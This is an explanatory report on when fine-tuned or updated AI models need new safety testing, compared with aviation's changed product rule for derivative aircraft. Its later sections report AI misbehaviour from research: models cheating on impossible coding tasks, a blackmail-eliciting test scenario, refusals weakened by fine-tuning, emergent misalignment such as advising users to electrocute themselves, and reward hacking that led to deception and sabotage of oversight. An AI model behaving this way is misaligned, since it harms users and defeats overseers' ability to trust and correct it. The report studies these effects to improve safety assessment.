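# When a modified AI model needs a fresh safety assessment: fine-tuned and updated models compared with derivative aircraft

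## What does it mean for a new version to inherit a safety claim?

Developers keep changing large language models after release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November 2026, ten weeks after the company released version 5.1 of the same model. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after giving up on version 6.1. Before a release, the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour and publishes the results in a document called a system card. Some of these tests are expensive and need human participants, so developers do not repeat every test for every version. Part of the argument that a new version is safe then rests on an inherited safety claim, which is a claim the developer applies to the new version although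 its evidence came from tests of an earlier one, called the baseline.

Claude Opus 4.1 is a clear case. Anthropic (2025) published a long system card for Claude Opus 4 in May. In August it released Opus 4.1 with a 22-page supplement, the *System Card Addendum* (2025). Anthropic did not describe in the supplement how it made the new version. It probably trained Opus 4 further, since it called 4.1 an updated version and expected its behaviour to stay largely the same because of how it was constructed.

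Because of that expectation, Anthropic ran a shortened set of tests. It repeated many of the automated tests but left out trials with human participants and expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get harmful help from a model. It also commissioned no new testing from its government partners before release, and wrote that the outside assessments of Opus 4 "remain relevant". Anthropic advised customers to move from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 "for all uses", while relying partly on outside testers' findings about Opus 4 to support the safety of Opus 4.1, which those testers had not examined before its release.

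### What a safety claim rests on

A safety claim is a statement that a product is acceptably safe in some respect. It rests on evidence and on assumptions about the product and how people will use it. The assumptions are easy to forget because they often go unstated, while the evidence is published in tables.

Engineers in older industries write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the practice began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965, and a standard definition requires the argument to show safety "for a given application in a given operating environment". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the same requirement to AI, so whoever writes the case must state its assumptions and the conditions under which it holds. AI companies have begun to adopt the practice. OpenAI listed safety cases among its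 new processes in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post from November 2026.

One common notation for safety cases consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that show how the evidence supports the claims. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to cyberattacks. The writer starts with a broad claim, for instance that the system cannot give attackers meaningful help, and splits it into narrower claims until each is specific enough for a test to provide evidence about it. In the template, a "defeater" is a reason why the evidence might fail to support the claim. An obvious defeater for an inherited claim is that the evidence concerns a different model.

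Spelled out for Opus 4.1 and biological weapons, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Testers examined Opus 4 and judged that it could not give substantial help to a state weapons programme of moderate means.
2. Opus 4.1 does not differ from Opus 4 in any way that would have changed their judgement.
3. So Opus 4.1 could not give such help either.

The inherited claim depends entirely on the assumption that the new version is the same as the old one. Anthropic supported this assumption with test results. On a test of creative biology, the new model scored 0.48 and the old one 0.47, each with a margin of 0.09, and the new model improved slightly on two of six computational biology tasks. These results are decent evidence against differences between the versions, but only those that an automated test can detect. If the new version had become more useful to a skilled person working with it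 over several days, but no better at answering set questions, these scores would not have shown it.

The evidence about the baseline can also be wrong. One of Anthropic's tests gives a model impossible coding tasks to see whether it cheats or says it can't complete them. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Opus 4 cheated 5% of the time when instructed not to. Anthropic disclosed in the August supplement that the true figure was 19%, and corrected the original card in September. Opus 4.1, the new version, cheated 18% of the time. The uncorrected figure would have made it look more than three times as prone to cheating as Opus 4, although the two models cheated at about the same rate.

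A model can also inherit a safety claim from an earlier copy of the same version. Anthropic noted that it ran a simulated scenario designed to elicit blackmail on copies still in training, which were "extremely similar, but not identical" to the models it released. Applying those results to the released models requires a small assumption that they behave the same way.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.1, it described the model's safety mitigations as largely the same as those for GPT-5, but published new results for its basic safety tests. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, uses almost the same wording for GPT-5.2 and refers back to the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. A chain of such comparisons can be weak even if each one is sound, because small differences that seemed acceptable at each step can add up.

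### Reused evidence and grandfathered rules

So far "inheriting" has meant reusing evidence. A test of the old version counts for the new one because the thing tested has not changed. People also use the word for grandfathering, in which the authority judges the new version by the older rules that applied to its baseline, although a wholly new product would have to meet today's rules.

In an invented example, a firm wins approval for an electric heater in 2010. In 2020 the regulator starts requiring a switch that cuts the power when a heater tips over. In 2025 the firm releases a new version of the heater.

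If the regulator insists on the 2020 rules, the firm has to fit the switch and test it. But if the power cord hasn't changed, the firm can reuse its 2010 test of the cord as evidence without any grandfathering.

Now suppose the regulator lets the new version meet the 2010 rules, but the firm has redesigned every part, including the cord. The firm must rerun all the 2010 tests because none of the old results apply to the new heater. The new version is still grandfathered, so it can leave out the tip-over switch even though the firm can't reuse any of its old evidence.

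Reuse goes wrong if the cord turns out to differ from the one that was tested, and a new test can correct that error. Grandfathering can leave a product less safe than a new product is required to be, even if every test is recent and accurate. Whether to accept that is a decision about cost and fairness to the manufacturer, which further testing cannot resolve.

Opus 4.1 involved reuse but no grandfathering under Anthropic's own standards. Anthropic measured it against the same danger thresholds as Opus 4, and some of the tests were newer because Anthropic had extended its single-question safety tests to more areas of its usage policy since May.

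Aviation has to deal with both kinds of inheritance. A type certificate is the aviation authority's approval of an aircraft design, and it covers every aircraft built to that design. To obtain it, the manufacturer must show that the design meets a particular dated set of airworthiness rules, called the certification basis. Because the rules are dated, altering an old design raises a question about grandfathering, which is which edition of the rules the altered aircraft must meet, as well as a question about evidence. Aviation's changed product rule exists to settle which edition applies. Anyone who proposes to treat AI models like derivative aircraft should therefore say which kind of inheritance they mean.

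### What is inside a model

Whether old evidence still applies to a new version depends on what changed. A language model consists mainly of weights, a very long list of numbers that a program combines with the user's text to produce a reply. Training sets the weights through a very large number of small automatic adjustments.

Pre-training is the first large training run. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across a huge body of writing, and the training program adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Post-training is all the training that follows, including practice on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program strengthens whatever earned a high score. A model's habit of refusing dangerous requests comes largely from post-training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos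 5.1 describes this later training as aimed at turning the model into an assistant that behaves according to a written set of values.

Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on new data, usually with far less computation than the original training took. Engineers count that computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per weight for each fragment of text. A model with 10 billion weights that trains on a trillion fragments thus uses

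$$6 \times 10^{10} \times 10^{12} = 6 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million fragments uses $6 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, one hundred-thousandth as much. The FLOP count measures how much computation a change took, but it doesn't directly measure the change's effect, since a short run can undo a model's refusals.

### Six ways a released model changes

Only some changes touch the weights.

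1. The maker trains the model further. The weights change, though the name may not. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an update of 6 August, ChatGPT received new versions of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, while the July versions stayed in use in Codex, the company's coding product. OpenAI tells them apart by month. A safety claim about "GPT-5.6 Sol" is incomplete without one.

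2. Another company fine-tunes the model. The weights change here too, in that company's copy, and the original stays as it was. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that such a company can raise the risk by making the model more capable or by damaging its safety features, and can do either without meaning to. They also describe a split in knowledge that matters a good deal for inherited claims. The company that fine-tunes may know too little about the underlying model to judge the effect, and the original developer cannot foresee every alteration.

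3. The operator writes a new system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. The weights stay the same. Behaviour need not: when Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai, its chat site, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests. A test result from the site therefore does not automatically hold for a business that uses the model with a prompt of its own. Changes can also arrive together. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noticed, in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, that Anthropic had altered the site's system prompt at the time of the Opus 4.1 release, and expected trouble in telling the two effects apart.

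4. The operator gives the model new tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run programs. The weights stay the same, but the model can now act where before it could only write, and tests of its written answers cover only part of what it might do. Developers also build whole new products around an existing model. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the system card for GPT-6 Astra about "dots", always-on agents that run on that same model.

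5. The model gets more computation at the time of use. It may reason for longer before it answers, or work along several lines at once. The weights stay the same. What OpenAI calls gpt-5-thinking-pro is gpt-5-thinking in a setting of the latter sort. For the August update of GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested safety at the lowest reasoning settings, which account for most use, and dangerous capabilities at the highest, to find their upper limit. Both choices are sensible. They do leave an assumption in the safety claim, namely that the model behaves at least as well when it thinks longer. For Opus 4.1 there are figures on this point: Anthropic measured harmless responses to 98.45% of prohibited requests in the standard mode and 99.06% with extended thinking.

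6. The company swaps the model inside a product. No training need take place at that moment, but one set of weights gives way to another while the product keeps its name. ChatGPT users went from GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.6 in this way. A swap can even last for a single reply. When Claude Fable 5.2 blocks a request about cybersecurity, the older Opus 4.8 answers in its place, and for biology Opus 5 does, as reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic also recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than with Fable 5.1, so the mixture of models behind the product's answers shifted along with the version number.

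A safety claim may not carry over to a new version even if the weights are unchanged. Anthropic states that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable, which anyone may use, has additional filters that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted organisations. Safety claims about either model can depend on these filters. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) has a separate category, "constrained-based", for claims that safety holds only under certain limits. The claim that ordinary users cannot readily get help with an attack from Fable belongs in this category, so it would be a mistake to apply it to Mythos.

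## How does aviation decide whether a changed aircraft needs new certification?

The changed product rule sorts each major change to an aircraft into one of three classes. If the change is substantial, the manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate, as it would for a new design. If the change is significant, the manufacturer can amend the existing certificate but must meet the latest rules for the change and every part of the aircraft it affects. If the change is not significant, the manufacturer may usually keep to the older rules the aircraft already meets.

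United States federal regulations cover substantial changes to an aircraft in 14 CFR 21.19 and all other changes in 14 CFR 21.101. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains how to apply them in Advisory Circular 21.101-1B, *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016), which sets out an eight-step procedure. The circular isn't binding, but a company that chooses its method must follow all of it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a parallel rule, 21.A.101. EASA and the Brazilian and Canadian authorities also adopted the circular's tables of classified examples, so a manufacturer can expect similar answers from all four authorities.

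### The baseline and the running total

The company starts by identifying the baseline, which must be one exact configuration of the aircraft. A model name is not precise enough, because companies choose names for business reasons. Very different aircraft can share a name, and nearly identical ones can have different names. Whether a change is significant therefore doesn't depend on whether the aircraft gets a new name.

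Next the company describes the change in broad terms, such as a longer fuselage or more thrust, and adds in earlier changes of the same kind. In an FAA example, a company asks to raise an aircraft's weight by 5% after increases of 4% and 3% that did not update the rules the aircraft must meet. The FAA treats the proposal as an increase of about 12%. For airliners, the FAA classes an increase in design weight of more than 10% as significant, so the three increases together are significant even though none would be alone. Requiring companies to count past changes addresses the problem noted earlier for chains of model updates, where small differences add up.

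The running total counts changes made since the company last certified that part of the aircraft to newer rules. A company can therefore reset the total by meeting newer rules, but not by waiting. If a company plans several changes in sequence, the FAA expects it to disclose all of them in the first application and judges them together.

### Substantial, significant or neither

A change is substantial if it is so extensive that the aircraft needs "a substantially complete investigation of compliance" with the rules. The FAA interprets this to mean that most of the existing proof of compliance no longer applies, because the models and methods behind it are not valid for the changed aircraft. Examples for airliners include changing the number of engines, switching from an all-metal to an all-composite aircraft, and moving from subsonic to supersonic flight.

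If the change is not substantial, the company can choose to meet the latest rules. The change then needs no further classification, but the newer rules become the starting point for later related changes in the same area. A company that wants to use older rules must show that it is allowed to.

The applicant first sorts its changes into groups. Changes belong in the same group if one depends on another or if they serve the same purpose. For example, carrying more passengers may require a longer fuselage, and the added weight may require more thrust, so these changes form one group. A modernised flight deck installed at the same time is a separate change, since the aircraft could carry the extra passengers without it. The FAA judges each group separately.

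Under the text of section 21.101 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a change is automatically significant if it meets any of these criteria:

- The aircraft does not keep its general configuration. Adding slats to the front edge of the wing does this, as does converting a passenger aircraft into a freighter with a cargo door.
- The aircraft does not keep its principles of construction, for example because the manufacturer replaces metal with composite material in the primary structure.
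- The assumptions used for certification no longer hold. This happens if the manufacturer pressurises a cabin that was unpressurised, or if an aircraft designed to operate from land will now operate from water.

An aircraft can meet the criterion about assumptions with little or no physical change. For example, approving an aircraft for longer diversions in extended operations (flights on routes far from the nearest alternative airport) is normally a significant change. According to the FAA, the approval generally isn't significant if the manufacturer originally designed the aircraft for those diversions, since the old assumptions still hold.

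Some classifications depend on a numerical threshold. For example, an increase of more than 10% in thrust or cabin pressure differential is significant. Other classifications take judgement. The FAA thinks that giving pilots touchscreens would typically leave the old assumptions intact, but that voice controls would probably invalidate them.

| Finding | Test | Consequence | Examples for airliners |
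|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | Most existing proof of compliance no longer applies | New type certificate | Four engines to two; all metal to all composite |
| Significant | New configuration, new principles of construction or invalid assumptions | Latest rules for the change and affected areas, unless an exception applies | Longer cabin; passenger aircraft to freighter |
| Not significant | None of the above | Earlier rules may stand if they are adequate | New interior in a cabin of the same length; steel brakes to carbon |

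The company making the change proposes a classification for it and a list of the rules it intends to meet. The FAA decides on both, whether or not that company designed the aircraft.

### Affected areas

Once a change is significant, the company has to work out which areas of the aircraft it affects. An affected area is any part or characteristic of the aircraft that needs new proof of compliance. Altered parts are easier to identify than unaltered parts that the change also affects. In an FAA example, an aircraft gains an extra fuel tank and a fuel-conditioning unit. The old tanks stay the same, but fuel now moves between tanks differently and the gauges must measure it differently, so the whole fuel system may become an affected area.

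Areas also include characteristics such as handling, performance and ease of escape in an emergency, all of which a longer fuselage can change. Anything outside the affected areas can stay under the old rules if the company gives the FAA an acceptable reason for thinking it unaffected.

The FAA does not require some knock-on changes, called secondary changes, to meet its latest rules. A change is secondary if engineers alter a part only to restore what the aircraft could already do, and the alteration requires no new limits or instructions. The FAA expects such cases to be obvious, so a change doesn't qualify if the company has to argue at length that it is secondary.

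### When the latest rules need not apply

Even in an affected area, a company can ask to meet an earlier rule by arguing that the latest one would "not contribute materially to the level of safety" or would be impractical to meet. The earlier rule can't be older than the one the baseline already meets.

The first exception covers a design that is nearly as safe as the latest rule would make it. In one of the FAA's examples, a company adds winglets to an airliner and needs a few new fasteners in the wing fuel tanks. The latest rule requires lightning protection for the structure. The company fits fasteners with sealed caps, which exceed the old requirement but fall short of the new one. If the company can show that full compliance would not materially improve safety, the FAA can accept the older rule, and the sealed caps become a required part of the design.

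A good service record can support the same argument. The FAA sees little reason to require changes to a well-understood design only because a newer standard exists, unless it wrote that standard to correct a fault in the design. It also excludes service experience that isn't relevant to the new standard, because a safe record under old conditions is weak evidence about a hazard the aircraft hasn't yet encountered.

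Under the exception for impractical rules, a company accepts that the latest rule would make the aircraft safer but argues that the gain is too small to justify the cost of redesign and testing. It can't cite its small size or the need to redraw its documents as reasons. The FAA concedes that clear criteria are hard to specify. In a review of past airliner projects, it found that it had sometimes allowed an older rule when the design nearly met the latest one and full compliance would have cost a great deal for very little extra safety.

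For every change, significant or not, the FAA finally checks whether the proposed rules are adequate. If they aren't, it can impose a later rule or write special conditions, which limits grandfathering even for small changes. Suppose a company installs an electronic display of speed and altitude data on an old airliner whose rules don't cover lightning or strong radio fields. The FAA will require protection against both, even though it classed the change as not significant.

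### A longer cabin and a refitted cabin

Suppose a manufacturer wants to lengthen an airliner to carry more passengers. It names the exact configuration it will lengthen and lists the longer fuselage, added weight and added thrust as one group. The change isn't "substantial", because the manufacturer can reuse much of its earlier proof. But the FAA classes a longer cabin as "significant", because it alters the general configuration and invalidates assumptions used for certification.

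The manufacturer must now identify the affected areas, which are likely to include performance and handling. The cabin interior is also affected, even if the seats are the same as before, because a longer fuselage moves differently in an emergency landing and more people have to get out. These areas must meet the latest rules unless the manufacturer gets an exception. If the added length is small and the extra seats and overhead bins are identical to the existing ones, the FAA may accept the old rules for the extra seats and bins, because applying the latest rules to a short stretch of cabin may not make the aircraft materially safer. The finished aircraft then meets rules from different years.

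If the manufacturer leaves the fuselage alone and fits new seats, galleys, lavatories, ceiling panels and storage, the FAA classes the change as not significant. It does so because the general configuration, the principles of construction and the assumptions used for certification all stay the same, even though passengers would probably notice the new interior more than a few extra rows. The manufacturer still has to prove that the interior meets the rules, but it can use the old ones. The FAA could add special conditions if the interior has an unusual feature.

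The same reasoning can let a new interior meet a lower standard than the one it replaces. The FAA describes an airliner whose original certification rules did not include a later requirement for seats that withstand crash forces. A company installs an interior and certifies it to the later requirement because the operator is required to have such seats. The operator then sells the aircraft to another operator that is not required to have them. The new owner can replace the interior without meeting the seat requirement, because the FAA compares the new interior with the original aircraft, not with the interior it replaces.

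### Why the FAA changed the default

Before 2000, a manufacturer could generally keep using the old rules for a changed aircraft. According to the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026), the earlier version of section 21.101 required later rules for a newly designed or almost wholly redesigned component or system if the old rules did not provide adequate standards for it. The FAA reversed this default in 2000, and the latest rules now apply unless the company qualifies for an exception.

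The Department of Transportation attributed the reversal to manufacturers bringing out fewer completely new designs and more aircraft with multiple changes to old ones. The FAA wrote in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) that small approved changes had added up to significant differences from the original product, and that many changes had not had to meet the latest standards.

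The 2000 rule required a company to show that the "changed product" met the applicable standards, which, read literally, covers the whole aircraft. In December 2012 the FAA narrowed the wording to "the change and areas affected by the change". This phrase appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), in the related section on approving major changes, and in the current eCFR text of section 21.101. The FAA described the amendment as clarifying what it had intended in 2000.

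The changed product rule came under scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had certified the MAX by amending the type certificate of the 737, a design from the 1960s. In both accidents, flight control software that Boeing had added to the MAX repeatedly pushed the nose down. A panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported on the flight control system in October 2019. When granting exceptions to the rule, the FAA had sometimes allowed an aircraft to meet an older rule on condition that it had particular safety features, but FAA guidance did not explain how such conditions should work. One of the panel's recommendations was that the FAA define these conditions and describe their intended use.

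Congress addressed the rule in section 117 of the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The International Authorities Working Group then reviewed the rule and, in *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022), proposed changes to both the regulation and the guidance. In April 2024 the FAA set up an advisory committee to consider these proposals and the requirements of section 117. In the committee's charter, *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee* (2024), the FAA asks for objective criteria to separate significant changes from substantial ones.

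### Measuring change from a fixed reference

The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee delivered its final report in December 2024 and, after the FAA asked for more detail, submitted an addendum in July 2026. The committee's 23 voting members come from manufacturers, other aviation companies and trade associations. Sixteen agreed with the addendum as written, six agreed with comments or exceptions, one returned no ballot and nobody voted against. The vote shows broad agreement within the industry but does not establish that the authorities agree, and they had objected to the committee's drafts on several points.

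Under the largest proposed change, the FAA would compare every later version of an aircraft with a reference type design when deciding whether a change is substantial. This design is a fixed configuration that meets a single edition of the airworthiness rules throughout, whereas the parts of an ordinary baseline may comply with rules of many different dates. The proposal addresses the way an aircraft family can grow over decades through versions that may each differ only moderately from the last.

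A manufacturer could restart the count of accumulated change, but only after bringing an entire later version up to one edition of the rules. That version could then serve as a new reference, and one certificate could have several. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee gives the example of a version that met the 2016 rules except for three sections, where older rules still applied. It could serve as a reference after two further changes brought it into line with those sections.

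The committee does not generally favour the reference type design, and offered its version as a compromise in case the FAA goes ahead. The international authorities wanted the whole aircraft to meet the agreed edition, with no exceptions that revert to earlier rules. The manufacturers worried mainly about timing. An application to change an airliner's certificate lasts five years, and many significant changes take longer. The manufacturer then has to move its application date forward, so newer rules apply to the change. If the reference had to be updated as well, the manufacturer would have to show that the whole aircraft met each new edition. The committee warned of large commercial consequences and said manufacturers might abandon safety improvements.

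Its compromise is to fix the reference to the rules in force when the manufacturer first applied. In one example, a manufacturer applies in February 2023 to certify a version with new engines by December 2027. The project is delayed by two years, so the application date moves to February 2025. Four newer amendments now apply to the engines and the areas they affect, but the reference for the whole aircraft stays at the rules of early 2023. This seems reasonable because the reference is still far more uniform than an ordinary baseline, though it will be several years old when the aircraft enters service.

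Another proposal could make new type certificates rarer. At present, a change is substantial when most of the existing proof no longer applies. Under the committee's proposal, a change would be substantial only if "nearly all" of the compliance data needs replacing and the manufacturer can reuse little or none of it. The international authorities had instead based the test on whether the manufacturer must evaluate its findings again, even if it can then reuse some of them. A manufacturer that had to reconsider almost everything, but found that half its old tests were still valid, would probably need a new certificate under the authorities' reading but not under the committee's.

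### When do the old assumptions fail?

The current guidance defines the assumptions used for certification as the evaluations and decisions that led the authority to approve the baseline's characteristics. Its examples include flight limits, crashworthiness, the aircraft's role and pilot training. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee found this criterion hard to apply consistently, and reported a perception that people use it as a "wild card" to class changes as significant.

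In 2024 the committee proposed treating the assumptions as invalid if the change brings new kinds of hazard, or if the manufacturer can no longer reuse or extrapolate its approach to showing compliance. The international authorities found this definition ambiguous and possibly too restrictive. They also objected to letting a manufacturer avoid having a change classed as significant by extending its old data to new conditions. The committee replied that it had meant extending the approach, not the data, but it still dropped the word "extrapolated".

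The 2026 version defines the assumptions as the conditions under which the manufacturer showed that the aircraft complies, including its configuration, behaviour, environment and intended use. They no longer hold if a change creates or alters hazards to the point that the manufacturer cannot reuse its original approach to compliance, for instance because engineers need a new kind of test.

Under this definition, a change isn't significant just because it needs more testing. One of the committee's new examples for helicopters is an increase of less than 10% in maximum take-off weight, which isn't significant because it may need tests and analysis but no new methods. The committee also lists flight deck software updates as not significant, provided they don't affect how the crew interact with the aircraft or require new verification methods. It reasons that software changes generally introduce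 no new hazards at the level of the whole aircraft. That is a strong generalisation, given that the 737 MAX accidents involved flight control software, and a regulator would need to check the exceptions carefully.

### Should newer rules make a change significant?

The FAA's documents conflict on whether a later, stronger rule can make a change to an aircraft significant. Section 21.101 requires the FAA to consider a change together with "all related revisions to the applicable regulations", but the circular rules out classing a change as significant on the grounds that a later rule is important. Suppose a manufacturer replaces the avionics of an old airliner, and the FAA has strengthened its rules on crew alerts since the airliner was certified. The FAA might treat the stronger rules as a reason to class the new avionics as significant, or it might look only at how much the aircraft has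 changed.

The international authorities want this decision to take newer rules into account. Regulators often write a new rule because they have learned about a hazard, and that knowledge may show that an old assumption was wrong. Besides crew alerting, the authorities cite fuel tank safety when a manufacturer changes a wing.

The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee recommends that the FAA look only at the change to the aircraft when deciding whether that change is significant. If newer rules also counted, the committee argues, authorities would disagree about which ones were important enough, and manufacturers could not predict the result. The committee is also worried about cost. If one new rule made a change significant, the manufacturer would have to meet the latest version of every rule for the affected areas, and might give up on a safety improvement to an old aircraft.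 The exceptions would reduce this effect, but the manufacturer would have to argue for each one. The committee adds that it knows of no case in which a newer rule made a change significant when the change itself did not qualify. This is weak support, because companies following the circular would not classify changes that way.

The committee would replace the authorities' approach with one that lets a manufacturer use earlier rules only if they are adequate. The FAA could then require the newer crew alerting rule for the new avionics and keep the older rules for everything else. Both sides want important new rules to apply to old designs, but they disagree about whether applying one such rule should mean applying all the other new rules too.

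### How far does a change reach?

The committee also proposed a stricter method for finding the areas a change affects, after the authorities rejected its first version. The first version let manufacturers consider cost while still identifying those areas. The authorities insisted that manufacturers identify the affected areas first and ask for exceptions afterwards.

In the new method, engineers classify every component, function and characteristic of the aircraft as directly affected, indirectly affected, undetermined or unaffected. They must then investigate each undetermined item and reclassify it. If the investigation is inconclusive, the item counts as indirectly affected. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee illustrates this with a new wing. The wing is directly affected, and the part of the fuselage that carries it is indirectly affected because the forces on that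 part have changed. If it is unclear whether the forces further back have changed too, engineers can attach strain gauges to the fuselage and compare the readings in flight with those from the old aircraft. They extend the affected area wherever the readings differ, until they reach a part where nothing has changed.

Some rules extend the affected area further. A company that replaces a single cockpit display physically alters the screen, its bracket and its wiring. But a system safety rule requires engineers to consider what happens when equipment fails. A faulty display might mislead the pilots or cause trouble in another system, so the affected area includes the systems that contribute to the same failure.

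Under this method, whether a change affects a part is a separate question from whether the manufacturer can reuse old evidence about it. Suppose an old test loaded a part far beyond what the original aircraft required, and the heavier new version still falls within the tested range. The manufacturer can reuse the test, but the part still counts as affected because the conditions it faces have changed, and the manufacturer has to show that the old test covers the new conditions. The FAA had taken this position when it asked for the addendum.

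The committee acknowledges that in many complex systems, engineers can't prove that conditions are unchanged without more or less repeating the full demonstration of compliance. The area then counts as affected, so the manufacturer bears the burden when the effects of a change are uncertain.

All of these are recommendations. The FAA aimed to update the rule by the end of 2025, according to Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* in Aviation Week, but in July 2026 the committee was still advising the agency on what to propose. In the FAA Reauthorization Act of May 2024, Congress directed the FAA to propose letting the public comment before it approves any exception for impracticality. The same section requires a final rule within three years, according to a paper published by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024), so the deadline is May 2027.

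## What happens to a model's tested behaviour when the model is modified?

Nobody can trace the effects of fine-tuning as reliably as engineers can use strain gauges to trace the effects of a new wing. Training can adjust weights throughout a language model, and the same weights contribute to answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers therefore mostly compare results from the same tests run before and after a change. In some of these experiments, a short training run on one subject changed the model's behaviour on many other subjects, but in others a run of the same length changed almost nothing.

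### Harmless data can weaken refusals

In an early experiment, Qi, Zeng and colleagues imitated what an ordinary customer might do (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023). They fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI or Meta prohibits, and had GPT-4 rate each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5.

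Before fine-tuning, 5.5% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers received the worst rating. After one pass through a collection called Alpaca, 31.8% did. For Llama the figure rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. A second collection, Dolly, did slightly less damage. A company that fine-tuned one of these models and kept relying on refusal tests of the original would have badly underestimated how often its own version gave harmful help. (People who set out to remove a model's safeguards can do so with very little training, as Qi and colleagues also found.)

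Both models' refusals weakened more on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than on other subjects, so a quick retest limited to those other subjects could have missed much of the damage. A higher learning rate, which makes each adjustment of the weights larger, generally weakened refusals further, but extra passes through Alpaca did not necessarily do so.

These models date from 2023, and the evidence about newer ones is mixed. The most alarming result comes from *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), a study of three models that process sound. After training on harmless recordings, the rate of compliance with unsafe requests rose from single digits to as much as 87.12%. That maximum came from specially selected recordings, so it is not typical.

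The most reassuring result is in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned eight open-weight models (models whose developers have published the weights) on flawed answers, and fine-tuned fresh copies on good answers to the same questions. The good answers caused almost no overall increase in bad behaviour. But the researchers used a low learning rate and trained only a small set of added weights, known as an adapter, whereas Qi and colleagues had adjusted all of Llama's weights. It's therefore hard to tell whether newer models are more robust or the milder training explains the result.

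Researchers still don't agree on why training on harmless data can weaken refusals. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), some think that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply and a small share of the weights. If so, training that changes how a model begins its replies could weaken refusals even though nothing in the data concerns harm. Others look for an explanation in the data, for instance in how closely it resembles the examples from the original safety training.

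One defence is to mix refusals into the new training data. Qi and colleagues tried this when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset. Adding 500 safety examples cut the rate of harmful answers from 31.8% to 19.7%, still far above the original model's 5.5%, and 1,000 examples did no better than 500. These results suggest that mixing in refusals is worth doing, but that the fine-tuned model still needs new refusal tests.

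### Training on one flawed task

Fine-tuning can also produce bad behaviour that appears nowhere in the training data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to Domingues and colleagues, it advised users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for humanity to be eradicated. Turner, Soligo and colleagues report that Betley's team surveyed experts before publishing and found that the result was highly unexpected.

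How often the model misbehaves depends heavily on the questions it is asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original figure of 20% came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked for their interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein then repeated the experiment on GPT-4o with 240 prompts of their own and still found the effect, which was strongest on a test of deception.

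Training on bad advice can also make a model misaligned, as training on insecure code can. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on each set made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, by which they meant that it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. For example, after training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money with a list that began with robbing a bank. Training on good advice about the same subjects did not make the model misaligned.

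Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are harder to spot when checking training data. Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad examples, and found that making a quarter of the health advice bad was enough to cause mild misalignment. For code, three quarters of the examples had to be bad.

Reward hacking is a more realistic danger than deliberate training on bad advice, which few companies would do. In reinforcement learning, a model may learn to score highly without doing the task, such as by exploiting a weak test of its code, and training then strengthens that habit. Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks. It showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight than before, but a developer that repeated only their main misalignment test would have missed this, because the model scored 0% for misalignment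 on it.

Anthropic has since reported emergent misalignment from reward hacking in its production training. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) followed this up at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The "some" in the title suggests that they replicated the result only in part.

### Why would flawed code change other answers?

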